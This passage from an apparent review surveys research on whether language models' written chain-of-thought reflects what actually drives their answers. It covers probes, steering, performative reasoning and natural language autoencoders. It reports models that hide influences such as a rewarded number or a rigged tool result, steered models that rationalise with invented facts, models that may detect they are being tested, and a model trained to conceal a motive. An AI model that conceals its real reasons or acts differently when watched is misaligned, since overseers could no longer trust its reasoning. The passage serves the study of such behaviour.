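Researchers can also test whether meaning matters by training models on reasoning unrelated to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find routes through mazes. Each training example contained a standard route-finding program's record of its search, followed by the route. For some models, the researchers swapped the records between mazes, so that each maze had another maze's record but its own correct route.

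The models trained on swapped records did as well as those trained on the right ones, and better on some unfamiliar mazes. In one case, the swapped version solved 95.4% and the normal version 62.1%. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct routes, one swapped model solved 99.5% of familiar mazes and its normal counterpart 89.6%. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes a similar result in question answering, where models fine-tuned on incorrect steps and correct answers outperformed models fine-tuned on correct steps.

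Some of the same researchers then found a clear limit, using the word problems about manatees. The table puts the two experiments side by side:

| Text before the answer in training | Familiar mazes | Word problems, 15 calculations | Word problems, 20 calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 24.7% | 18.0% |
| Correct steps | 79.9% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| Steps from another problem | 83.3% | 19.9% | 16.5% |

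Irrelevant steps helped very little on the longest word problems, since a model that always answered zero would get about 15% of the word problems right. They did little harm on short problems. Puduppully and colleagues report that the swapped models solved nearly every problem with four or fewer calculations, as we would expect if a model can complete a short chain of calculations in one run but not a long one.

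It is less clear why irrelevant records helped so much with mazes. They may have worked as filler that gave the model extra computation to process the maze. Also, unlike the answer to a word problem, which is a single number, the answer to a maze is a long route that the model writes one move at a time, so it can do some of the serial work while answering. Training a maze model with equally long strings of dots in place of the records would help test the filler explanation.

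Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on relevant but partly unreadable steps, scrambling the tokens in the first 30% of each solution's sentences. The model learned to write scrambled text itself, and it solved 74.9% of the problems that required 15 calculations, three times as many as the model trained without steps. When they scrambled only the first 10% of sentences, accuracy matched that of the model trained on correct steps, even on problems longer than any in training.

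The scrambled part still contained the right names and numbers, so it could pass results to later steps even though no person could follow it. This resembles the private code that Levy and colleagues imagined, though the researchers had to train the models to use it.

Training on perfect reasoning didn't guarantee readable reasoning either. On problems with 23 calculations, well beyond its training, 31.6% of the correct answers from the model trained on correct steps came after invalid steps. Just over half of these chains contained no faulty arithmetic or undefined names. The usual fault was using the wrong quantity. In the manatee problem, for example, a model could add the number of manatees to the number of ilea, instead of the number of glands, and still get 39 because both numbers are 21. The written number would still drive the answer, but a reader would misunderstand why the answer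 was correct.

These were very small models trained on artificial puzzles, so the percentages don't apply to commercial systems. The experiments do show that a text can help a model without being a valid argument, and that irrelevant text is a poor substitute when a problem needs many steps that depend on each other.

### Strange text, repairs and backup routes

Models rarely process text like the edited chains in these experiments, and odd wording can itself affect their answers. In one version of his experiment, Garcia replaced the final line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." 94 of Qwen 2.5-7B's 100 answers then had the wrong sign. Anyone who hadn't looked at the individual answers might have concluded that the model needed the missing line.

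Jia and Mu reply that models do meet text they didn't write, such as faulty output from a tool or a misleading document. They also found that the size of a numerical error made little difference. Raising a number by one misled Gemma almost as often as more than doubling it, with rates within four percentage points of each other. If strangeness were the main cause, larger errors should have had a larger effect. This is a good answer for planted numbers, but not for every kind of edit.

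A model that recovers the right answer after its reasoning is edited may still have relied on the text. A bookkeeper who notices an altered digit will correct it and reach the original total, but that total still came from the digits on the page. Jia and Mu therefore go too far when they hold that such a recovery means the text didn't determine the answer.

When a model doesn't follow an error in its reasoning, it is hard to judge whether it repaired the error or ignored it. Jia and Mu used another model to classify the cases where Gemma hadn't followed the error. Depending on how they worded the instructions, that model classified between 4% and 89% of these cases as ignoring the error. Their count of cases where Gemma followed the error doesn't depend on this wording, so it is much more trustworthy than any split of the remaining cases into repaired and ignored.

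A model may also be able to work out an answer from the question even though it normally takes it from the written reasoning. When an experimenter deletes the reasoning, the model works from the question instead and gives the same answer. If "driving" means only that changing the reasoning would change the answer, the reasoning counts as merely accompanying the answer, even though the model had used it to produce the original answer. Planting an error is more revealing than deletion here, because the reasoning and the question then support different answers and the experimenter can see which one the model gives.

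In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that answering directly and answering after a chain-of-thought rely on overlapping features inside the model. Using a tool that separates activations into simpler features, they compared five models answering in both ways and found many features that were active in both. Removing these shared features made the answer less likely in either case, while removing the same number of other features had much less effect.

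Deleting the text might therefore leave the internal basis of an answer in place. But Wang and colleagues looked only at questions where both routes led to the same answer, and they measured activations just before the model gave it, so some of the shared features may represent only the answer.

An experimenter could instead block the direct route from question to answer by showing the model its reasoning but not the question. If the model still reached the answer, the text would be sufficient on its own. But the model might ignore the text when it can also see the question.

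## Is the answer already inside the network before the reasoning is written?

Editing a chain-of-thought can show whether the answer depends on it, but not whether the model had an answer before it wrote anything. To find that out, researchers examine the model's activations. In *MicroLens* (2026), for example, Gemma-3-4B had to name the capital of the country where a celebrity was born. The researchers used a *lens*, a tool that translates activations into the words they make more likely. The lens ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark, from layer 25 of 34 upward, before the model had written any reasoning or mentioned Australia.

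The activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the written reasoning, which comes later, can't have put "Canberra" there. But what the model wrote next could still have changed its answer.

### Tracking the answer through a chain-of-thought

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked when an answer becomes readable in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The models answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The researchers tried to predict each final answer from the opening part of the chain-of-thought in three ways:

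- **Probe.** They saved the model's activations at every token, along with the letter it eventually chose. They trained a probe to predict that letter, right or wrong, from opening portions of random length. Then they tested it on new questions, using longer and longer portions.
- **Forced answering.** They cut the chain after a given step, inserted text that ended the reasoning and began the answer, and recorded the probability of each letter.
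- **Text-only reader.** Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the question and the reasoning so far. It had to say which option the first model was leaning toward, or "N/A" if the text gave no sign.

A probe that read one token at a time predicted DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers with an average accuracy of only 32%, where guessing gives about 25%. The researchers therefore used an *attention probe*, which learns which tokens matter most and combines their activations. It averaged 88% across all points in the chain. The same kind of probe trained on random letters scored only 28%, so the probe's flexibility can't explain the 88%.

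On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the reader could not name the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarize the contrast by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose. A difference near zero means that the reader's accuracy rose about as fast as that of the probe or forced answering.

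| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answering compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very large for DeepSeek-R1 but only about twofold for GPT-OSS. The measure also compares only rates of improvement, so it doesn't capture a steady lead of the probe over the reader. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe stayed somewhat ahead.

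Boppana and colleagues trained the probes on MMLU and used them on GPQA-Diamond without retraining them. They were less accurate there on average (68% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS), so a poor fit to the new questions might explain some of the difference between the two sets. But forced answering, which needs no training, shows the same pattern. The pattern is also consistent with the finding from edited reasoning that models rely more on their text when a task is hard.

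Boppana and colleagues instructed the reader not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, so it could name an answer only once the text leaned toward one. Without these instructions, a strong model could often have predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer to an easy question by answering the question itself. The gap therefore measures how long a model keeps writing without disclosing an answer that its activations already favor. Boppana and colleagues call this continued writing *performative* reasoning.

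One MMLU question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

Another question was about what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38, the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. Stopping at 90% confidence would have produced the wrong answer.

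Remarks such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" might just be a habit of style. To check this, Boppana and colleagues picked out the 215 of 522 MMLU responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These contained 0.020 such remarks per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. This suggests the remarks often reflect real uncertainty, but a twofold difference is too small to support the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The remarks also didn't consistently come just before or after a shift in the probe's prediction.

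Larger models also seem to have answers earlier. On MMLU, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the chain. The probe for the full 671-billion-parameter model was accurate almost from the start.

### Does the answer settle in one step?

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues used forced answering after every sentence. They tested three smaller models on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond, recording how confident the model was in its answer each time. The gain from sentence *i* is:

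gain(i) = confidence after sentence i − confidence after sentence i−1

The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest gain in confidence. In an invented example, confidence is 0.20 before any reasoning and 0.25, 0.90 and 0.92 after the first three sentences. The gains are 0.05, 0.65 and 0.02, so the boundary is the second sentence.

Real chains often looked like this. When GPT-OSS-20B solved competition mathematics problems, the largest gain was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Where the boundary fell depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of the reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%.

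Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the difficulty of the task, which seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues. But Scalena and colleagues excluded every problem the model could solve without reasoning, which is where we would expect the most performative reasoning. They also kept only chains that raised confidence in the correct answer by at least 50 percentage points. This guaranteed that confidence would rise in every chain they kept, but not that most of the rise would happen in one sentence.

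They also altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning about harder mathematics problems, either before or after the boundary, and made the model answer again:

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, numbers altered up to the boundary | Answer unchanged, numbers altered after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly mattered more, but the comparison is uneven. The researchers deleted everything after the earlier text when they altered it, but left the earlier working intact when they altered the later text. Even with that working intact, altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers. The model was evidently still using the later text, so the researchers' claim that later steps have little or no influence is too strong.

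Scalena and colleagues then trained probes to detect the boundary as the model wrote, so they could stop it there. The largest cut they report, 55% of the reasoning, was for Gemma on competition mathematics, where the probe also fired too early in 16% of chains and missed the boundary in 25%.

The effect on accuracy varied. On the same mathematics problems, stopping GPT-OSS-20B early cut its reasoning by 39% and kept 89% of its accuracy. A more cautious setting cut its reasoning by 26% and kept 98% of its accuracy. On logic puzzles, stopping early cut the reasoning by only 6%, yet accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. In Boppana and colleagues' experiments, stopping DeepSeek-R1 early cut its tokens by 68% on MMLU and 50% on GPQA-Diamond, and kept 97% of its accuracy on each.

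### Steering a model toward another answer

Two studies used steering to try to change a model's internal answer and see whether the reasoning changed to match.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon, before any reasoning. They then computed a direction:

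direction = average activations before "yes" answers − average activations before "no" answers

To predict an answer, they measured how closely a new question's activations pointed in this direction. They scored the predictions the same way as the dementia forecasts described earlier, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 on sports, social norms and anachronisms, but only from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Written reasoning also improved accuracy most on logical deduction, which suggests that the models worked out more of those answers while writing.

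The researchers then added or subtracted a multiple of the direction at every token the model wrote. As a control, they steered with equal strength in a random direction at right angles to it. For every model and task, steering toward the opposite answer flipped more answers than the control did. Strong random steering also flipped up to about half of the answers, as we would expect if it reduced the model to guessing.

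The steered models' reasoning went wrong in different ways:

- **False premises that support the answer.** One model had to judge a sentence about the soccer player Lionel Messi. When steered toward "plausible", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player. Another read that Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament, reversed the order, and concluded that Ada had won.
- **True premises that don't support the answer.** A model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.
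- **Both faults at once.** Some of this reasoning was close to nonsense, including an invented word, "choyevness".

Cox and colleagues argue that coherent false premises show that steering didn't simply break the model. That is fair for those cases, but they were a minority. In a random sample of 200 steered wrong answers, the model that graded the reasoning put 47 in the first group, 40 in the second and 108 in the third. It mistakenly labelled the reasoning in the other five as sound.

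Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how two models trained to reason at length, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decided whether to call a tool, such as a weather service. Probes predicted this decision before the first token of reasoning, with scores above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test. The probes' accuracy dipped early in the reasoning and then recovered.

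The researchers computed a steering direction in much the same way as Cox and colleagues and tried to flip 100 decisions of each kind. The results at the strongest settings were:

| Test and intended change | Qwen3-4B | GLM-Z1-9B |
|---|---|---|
| When2Call, prevent a tool call | 49% | 11% |
| When2Call, cause a tool call | 62% | 21% |
| BFCL, prevent a tool call | 26% | 58% |
| BFCL, cause a tool call | 53% | 79% |

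The abstract gives the overall range as 7% to 79%. Steering along an unrelated true-or-false direction of similar strength flipped no decisions, which is good evidence that the original direction was specific to calling tools.

In one example, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool changed the volume. Without steering, Qwen replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted the same problem but concluded that it should set the volume, and set it to 100. In another example, a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton. The steered model wrote that the search tool might need the state and asked for more details, although it had searched without trouble before.

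Two other models compared each steered response with the original and chose one of six descriptions. The table adds up the flipped decisions on which they agreed:

| Main change in the reasoning | Flips toward a tool call | Flips away from one |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, values or user intentions | 108 | 4 |
| Noted an obstacle, then dismissed it on weak grounds | 48 | 0 |
| Hesitated or repeated itself much more | 0 | 29 |
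| Argued one way, then switched | 4 | 32 |
| Argued smoothly for the new action | 1 | 23 |
| Total | 161 | 88 |

Almost all the made-up details appeared when researchers pushed a model to act. This may be because a tool call needs specific inputs, which the model has to make up if the user hasn't supplied them, while a doubt is enough to justify not acting. The grading models had information about which response the researchers had steered and in which direction, which may have made them too likely to label reasoning as rationalization.

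The steered models resemble the people who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had rejected. But those people were explaining a choice they had already made, while the steered models wrote their reasoning before answering. Steering could therefore have changed the reasoning, which could then have changed the answer. The "Baby Shark" example fits that account, because the model concludes in its reasoning that it should set the volume and then does so.

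Cox and colleagues reply that their models sometimes gave an answer that the written reasoning didn't support, as with the limes. In those cases the text is unlikely to explain the flip. But Cox and colleagues were also steering while the model wrote its answer, so they may have changed the answer directly rather than an earlier decision. They suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins. Another useful test would be to paste the steered reasoning into an unsteered run, as other researchers have done with reasoning influenced by hints.

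Steering can also fail where probes succeed. On the anachronism questions, Cox and colleagues' probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's answers with a score above 0.9, but steering flipped barely more answers than the random control did. They suggest that models trained to reason at length depend more on what they write. Esakkiraja and colleagues' results show that this isn't true for every such model and task.

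### Decision or next word?

In a chain-of-thought, a model often writes several candidate answers before settling on one. Just before it writes each candidate, its activations must contain the information needed to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) argue in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a probe may pick up this information and make it look as if the model has decided.

They tested this with artificial puzzles where the models' reasoning mentioned wrong candidates. At the token just before the first wrong candidate, they trained one probe to predict that candidate and another to predict the final answer. They used only reasoning that hadn't mentioned the final answer by that point.

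| Model | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The probes decoded the next word very well but the final answer hardly at all. Their scores also depended heavily on distance from the written answer. In Qwen's chains, a final-answer probe scored 18% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. Two tokens after the answer appeared, the score was back to 39%. A researcher who tested only the position one token before might think the model had just settled on an answer, when it was only about to write the word.

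A weak probe could also miss a decision that was there. Han and colleagues addressed this by adding an artificial final-answer signal to the activations. Their probe could detect it at a tenth of full strength, though a real signal might take a different form.

They also replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The model then wrote the second name 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no replacement. They call this experiment exploratory, but it suggests a model can mention a different candidate without changing its conclusion.

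The objection doesn't explain every early answer. Han and colleagues got the opposite result when they tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. The probe beat its baseline by 63 percentage points when predicting the final answer, but by only 23 when predicting the next option. Even before the reasoning had mentioned any option, the probe predicted the final answer 40 points better than the baseline. On questions the model got wrong, it predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12%, so it wasn't just detecting correct answers.

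It isn't clear why the results differ. The two experiments used different tasks, positions and types of probe, and an attempt to separate the effects of these changes failed because some of the probes didn't train properly. Han and colleagues still seem right to advise anyone who finds an answer in the activations to check whether the probe is reading the next candidate instead.

### Answers that appear late

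In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found that a probe could read a model's answer only after the reasoning. Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, the probe predicted the decision with a score of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 that a classifier got from the conversation text alone. At the end of the reasoning, the probe's score was 0.976.

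They also trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning. A probe could predict that version's decision from its activations at the prompt with a score of 0.997, so activations there can hold a decision if the model has already made one. The comparison suggests that the reasoning version decided while it was writing. The late score is limited evidence for this, because by then the activations reflect everything the model has written, and the probe may be detecting the conclusion in the text.

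The same study shows that forced answering can mislead. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with filler of the same length changed even more. Mendi and Bent explain that disrupting the format pushes the model toward what it does without reasoning, which in this case is to speak almost every time. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions back toward the originals, so the content of the reasoning had a modest effect.

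*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also found that models usually commit to an answer near the end of the chain. The researchers counted a model as committed only once it gave the correct answer when asked directly and kept giving it at every later point they tested. Probes could read intermediate values, such as the carries in a sum, much earlier.

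Transplanting activations is a stricter test than reading them. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers copied the activations at individual chain-of-thought tokens into a run in which the model answered immediately. On average, this recovered the answer for 17% of the tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The activations at some tokens therefore hold information that the network can use to answer directly, but transplanting them from most tokens didn't recover the answer.

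### What each method can establish

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts the final answer early | The activations contain information about the answer | Whether the model uses that information, and whether it will change its answer |
| Steering flips the answer | Changing the activations in that direction affects the answer | Whether the effect passes through the written reasoning |
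| Forced answering gives the final answer early | The model can already answer from the question and the text so far | Whether it would have stopped there, and whether the interruption affected it |

Probes and forced answering are more convincing together. For an easy MMLU question, both can give the final answer before the model has written much. Unless both are misleading in the same way, the model didn't need the rest of the reasoning to reach that answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes more extreme cases, in which a model commits to an answer and then doesn't use its written reasoning, even though that reasoning is often sound step by step.

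But a model may still be able to change an answer it has early. On Cox and colleagues' anachronism questions, probes predicted the answers almost perfectly before the reasoning was written, with scores of at least 0.988. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed only 2% to 14% of the answers, so the models didn't need the text to answer these questions. But replacing it with reasoning for the opposite answer changed 52% to 78% of the answers.

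### When later text still does work

Later text can correct a mistake, as in the Python example. Scalena and colleagues found many chains in which GPT-OSS-20B gave one answer with high confidence when interrupted but later settled on another. These chains averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. Different attempts at the same problem also tended to pass through the same temporary answers, which suggests that the model was working through real possibilities rather than switching at random.

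The value of checking is harder to see when it finds nothing wrong. If an accountant adds up a column twice and gets the same total, the second addition hasn't changed the answer, but it would have if the first had been wrong. Scalena and colleagues classify answers in hindsight, which tends to hide this benefit. They usually count a check as reasoning before the commitment if it overturns a confident answer, because that answer proved temporary, but as idle text after the commitment if it confirms the answer. To measure what checking contributes, researchers would have to take all the chains with a confident early answer and compare how often the later text corrects a wrong answer with how often it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

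Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, use a still looser definition. They count a model as committed once forced answering first gives the *correct* answer, and they label every later step "performative". A model could meet that definition with a lucky guess, then switch to a wrong answer and need the rest of its reasoning to get back to the right one.

They then trained models to write less of this later text by giving no reward for a correct answer if a probe had flagged its reasoning. On grade-school mathematics, the reasoning became 19% shorter and accuracy rose from 77.8% to 83.0%. On programming problems, the share of flagged responses fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. The best score during training rose from 30% to 37%, but the final score on 131 test problems fell from 21.4% to 18.3%. With so few problems, that fall could be due to chance, or the removed text may have been helping.

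Text written after the answer has settled might also affect the model's confidence or its reply to a follow-up question. Scalena and colleagues point out that forced answering can't detect either effect, because it measures only the answer.

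## What do models know that their reasoning does not say?

When a probe finds an answer early, the text may simply state the same answer later. A gesture-speech mismatch is different, because a child's hands can convey an idea that never appears in the words. The equivalent in a language model is a *model mismatch*, a difference in content between what the activations carry and what the text states. It can take three forms:

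| Kind of mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| A fact the model never outputs | A model never names a book's author in 1,000 attempts, but its activations favor the right name over every wrong one |
| A method the model uses but doesn't describe | A model makes good moves in a board game and then states the wrong rules |
| An answer that conflicts with the written working | A model derives x = 3, checks it and then answers x = 5 |

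### Facts a model recognizes but never produces

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models on about 1,700 questions about books' authors, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and people's spouses. The researchers sampled 1,000 short answers to each question, and if the correct answer never came up, they added it to the list.

They then scored every answer on the list. Some scores relied on the model's outward behavior, such as how likely it was to write the answer, or to say "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. Another came from a probe, which read the model's activations after it had processed the question and the answer together. The researchers measured knowledge by how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one:

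knowledge = correctly ranked pairs ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

One question for Gemma-2-9B was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Answer | Chance of writing it | Chance of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
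| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe detected more knowledge than any outward measure for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B. Asking a model to judge an answer always revealed more than looking at what it was likely to write. So some of what a model fails to say will come out when it is asked differently, much as children rated solutions they had only gestured higher than ones they had never expressed.

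In 7.2% of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers was right and the model gave the correct answer less than a 1% chance, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong one. Luck probably doesn't explain most of these cases. With ten different wrong answers, a random ranking would put the correct one first one time in eleven, and 1,000 attempts at a hard question probably produce many more than ten. The probe probably wasn't just favoring likely answers either. The right answers in its training examples were the ones the model was most likely to write, so a probe that had learned only to favor likely answers would have ranked these correct answers low.

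Gekhman and colleagues call this perfect knowledge, but that term is too strong. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked every pair correctly, but "Volvo" beat "BMW Group" by only 0.015, and even the top answer scored below 0.5. The correct answer was also in the model's input when the probe read its activations, so the experiment shows that the model can recognize a fact, but not that it can recall one.

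Across the three models, taking the most likely word at each step gave the right answer 21.2% of the time. Choosing whichever of the 1,000 answers the probe ranked highest raised this to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the list whenever it was missing would have raised it to 32.0%, which means that much of the hidden knowledge was useful only to someone who already had the answer.

### Rules a model follows but can't state

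In early 2026, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to do several tasks without writing any reasoning, then asked them to explain their choices and state the rules. One task was a game invented for the study, so the models couldn't have read about it. Two players each move one piece around a four-by-four board. A piece can capture the other only when moving off a "hot" square, and the hot squares form a checkerboard pattern.

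Both models got better at the game and at chess puzzles, but their explanations didn't improve. The models invented rules, for example that the square *between* the two pieces had to be hot. They could often state the rule for a simpler task, sorting numbers into increasing order, but anyone might guess that rule. Another task was to look up two numbers in a table and add them. The models often stated this rule correctly after training, but they had guessed it about as often before. Nisbett and Wilson likewise found that outsiders' guesses were as good as people's own explanations.

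There are two reasons for caution. The invented game has only 480 positions, so a model could learn many good moves without representing the rule. The training may also have damaged the models' ability to talk about the tasks. After long training on chess, they tended to answer questions about chess with a move.

The researchers also trained both models to write out their reasoning before each move in the invented game. The models learned to play but still couldn't state the correct rules, and gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it didn't know them. So a model can write out reasoning and improve at a task, yet still fail to describe how to do it. But the experiment doesn't show whether the written reasoning helped the models choose their moves.

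### Answers that conflict with the working

Sometimes a reader can see that a model's reasoning and answer conflict without looking inside the model. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) counts a response as contradictory if it derives one result, never withdraws it and then gives an incompatible answer. In one of its examples, the steps identify points 8 and 9 as mandatory stops on a route, but the final list leaves them out. Such contradictions suggest that something other than the written result determined the answer, but they don't show what it was.

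*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares 71 pairs of responses in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. Apart from remarks about where the answer came from, the reasoning in these pairs was 96% as similar as the reasoning in pairs with matching answers. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed with its answer, though some of the others had very few pairs. This suggests that the reasoning often did little to determine the answer, but a similarity score can stay high even when one decisive word, such as "not", changes.

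Steering produced the same kind of conflict when Cox and colleagues' model correctly described limes as the cheapest fruit and then rejected that statement. Conflicts between activations and text also arise without steering. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* describes a physics question on which Llama 3.1 8B's activations gave the correct option, B, a probability of at least 0.89 through all 15 steps of its reasoning. The written calculation gave a speed of 0.5 meters per second instead of the correct 1.58, and the model wrote that its result matched none of the options. The researchers conclude that the model "knows" the answer while its text computes another. But their measure tracked only the letter B, and a model could favor an option without having worked out the speed beside it.

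It is hard to say how common such conflicts are. The study classifies 15.5% of its 168,302 mismatch events as "contradictory states", but this category compares *when* an answer becomes readable in the activations with when it appears in the text. A model that favors the right answer before writing it can count as contradicting itself, even if the text later agrees. The category mostly measures timing, since the severity of these contradictions correlated at 0.94 with the severity of early commitment.

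### Turning activations into text

A probe finds only what researchers have trained it to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that needs no such target. It consists of two networks, both made from copies of the model under study:

1. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it.
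2. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original.

A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means a perfect copy. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Before this training, both networks are trained on summaries written by Claude, which gets the verbalizer writing readable English. *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, explains that the researchers can't check a description's accuracy directly because nobody knows what the activation encodes, so they use reconstruction as a substitute.

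The descriptions have revealed influences that the model's text left out. In one test, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference between them. The model gave odd numbers much more often, but steering with a random direction had less effect.

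In another test, a user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand, and a separate method of tracing influences inside the network supported this.

Safety researchers want to know whether a model suspects that it is being tested, because it might then behave better than usual. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any of them mentioned a test. In ordinary coding sessions, they flagged 4% of responses. On ten of 16 safety and ability tests, they flagged more than 5%, and on seven of those ten Claude never voiced suspicion in its text. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. But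 the method can miss suspicion. On a test that tempts Claude to commit blackmail, it voiced suspicion in its text more often than the descriptions revealed it.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

The descriptions often contain false details. For example, for a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's description might include a particular chronicle that the passage doesn't name. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and so are claims that recur at several tokens.

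In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction is the wrong test of an explanation. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, a witness who mistakes a butcher in a white coat for a doctor may still help the police find the butcher.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results give this argument some support. Deleting a true claim from the descriptions damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so accuracy does help. But deleting a false claim related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated false one, so a related falsehood can evidently help to identify an activation.

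Šekrst and Geld also question whether the descriptions show that Claude believes it is being tested. The activations might instead represent how artificial the prompt looks, and making the prompt more realistic would change the descriptions in either case. The two accept that the reward experiment shows a causal connection between the activations and Claude's choice, but not that the activations amount to a belief about rewards.

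Their argument is about what the training can guarantee, not how often descriptions are wrong. It has less force when researchers edit a description and then observe the change in behavior they predicted. But such tests have had mixed success. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" in the descriptions, the model followed the new plan only about half the time.

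The verbalizer could also be drawing on its own memory. The researchers studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study and taught to conceal a related motive. The study was about biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Some descriptions named the study, although it appeared nowhere in the autoencoder's training text. But the verbalizer began as a copy of this model, so it could have supplied the name from memory. Verbalizers trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases the model had learned, but not reward models, so memory can't be the whole explanation.

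Anthropic used natural language autoencoders when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using the autoencoders' descriptions to generate hypotheses, then testing these with other methods, which may require more resources. This is sensible because a description can give investigators a useful lead even if some of its claims are false.

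### Readable information and used information

A model may readily put only some of its activations into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents a tool for finding the ones it can in Anthropic's Claude models. For each word, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the model's chance of saying that word, immediately or later, and averaged this effect over 1,000 texts. This gave them a direction in the activations for each word, which they can use to read a concept or replace it.

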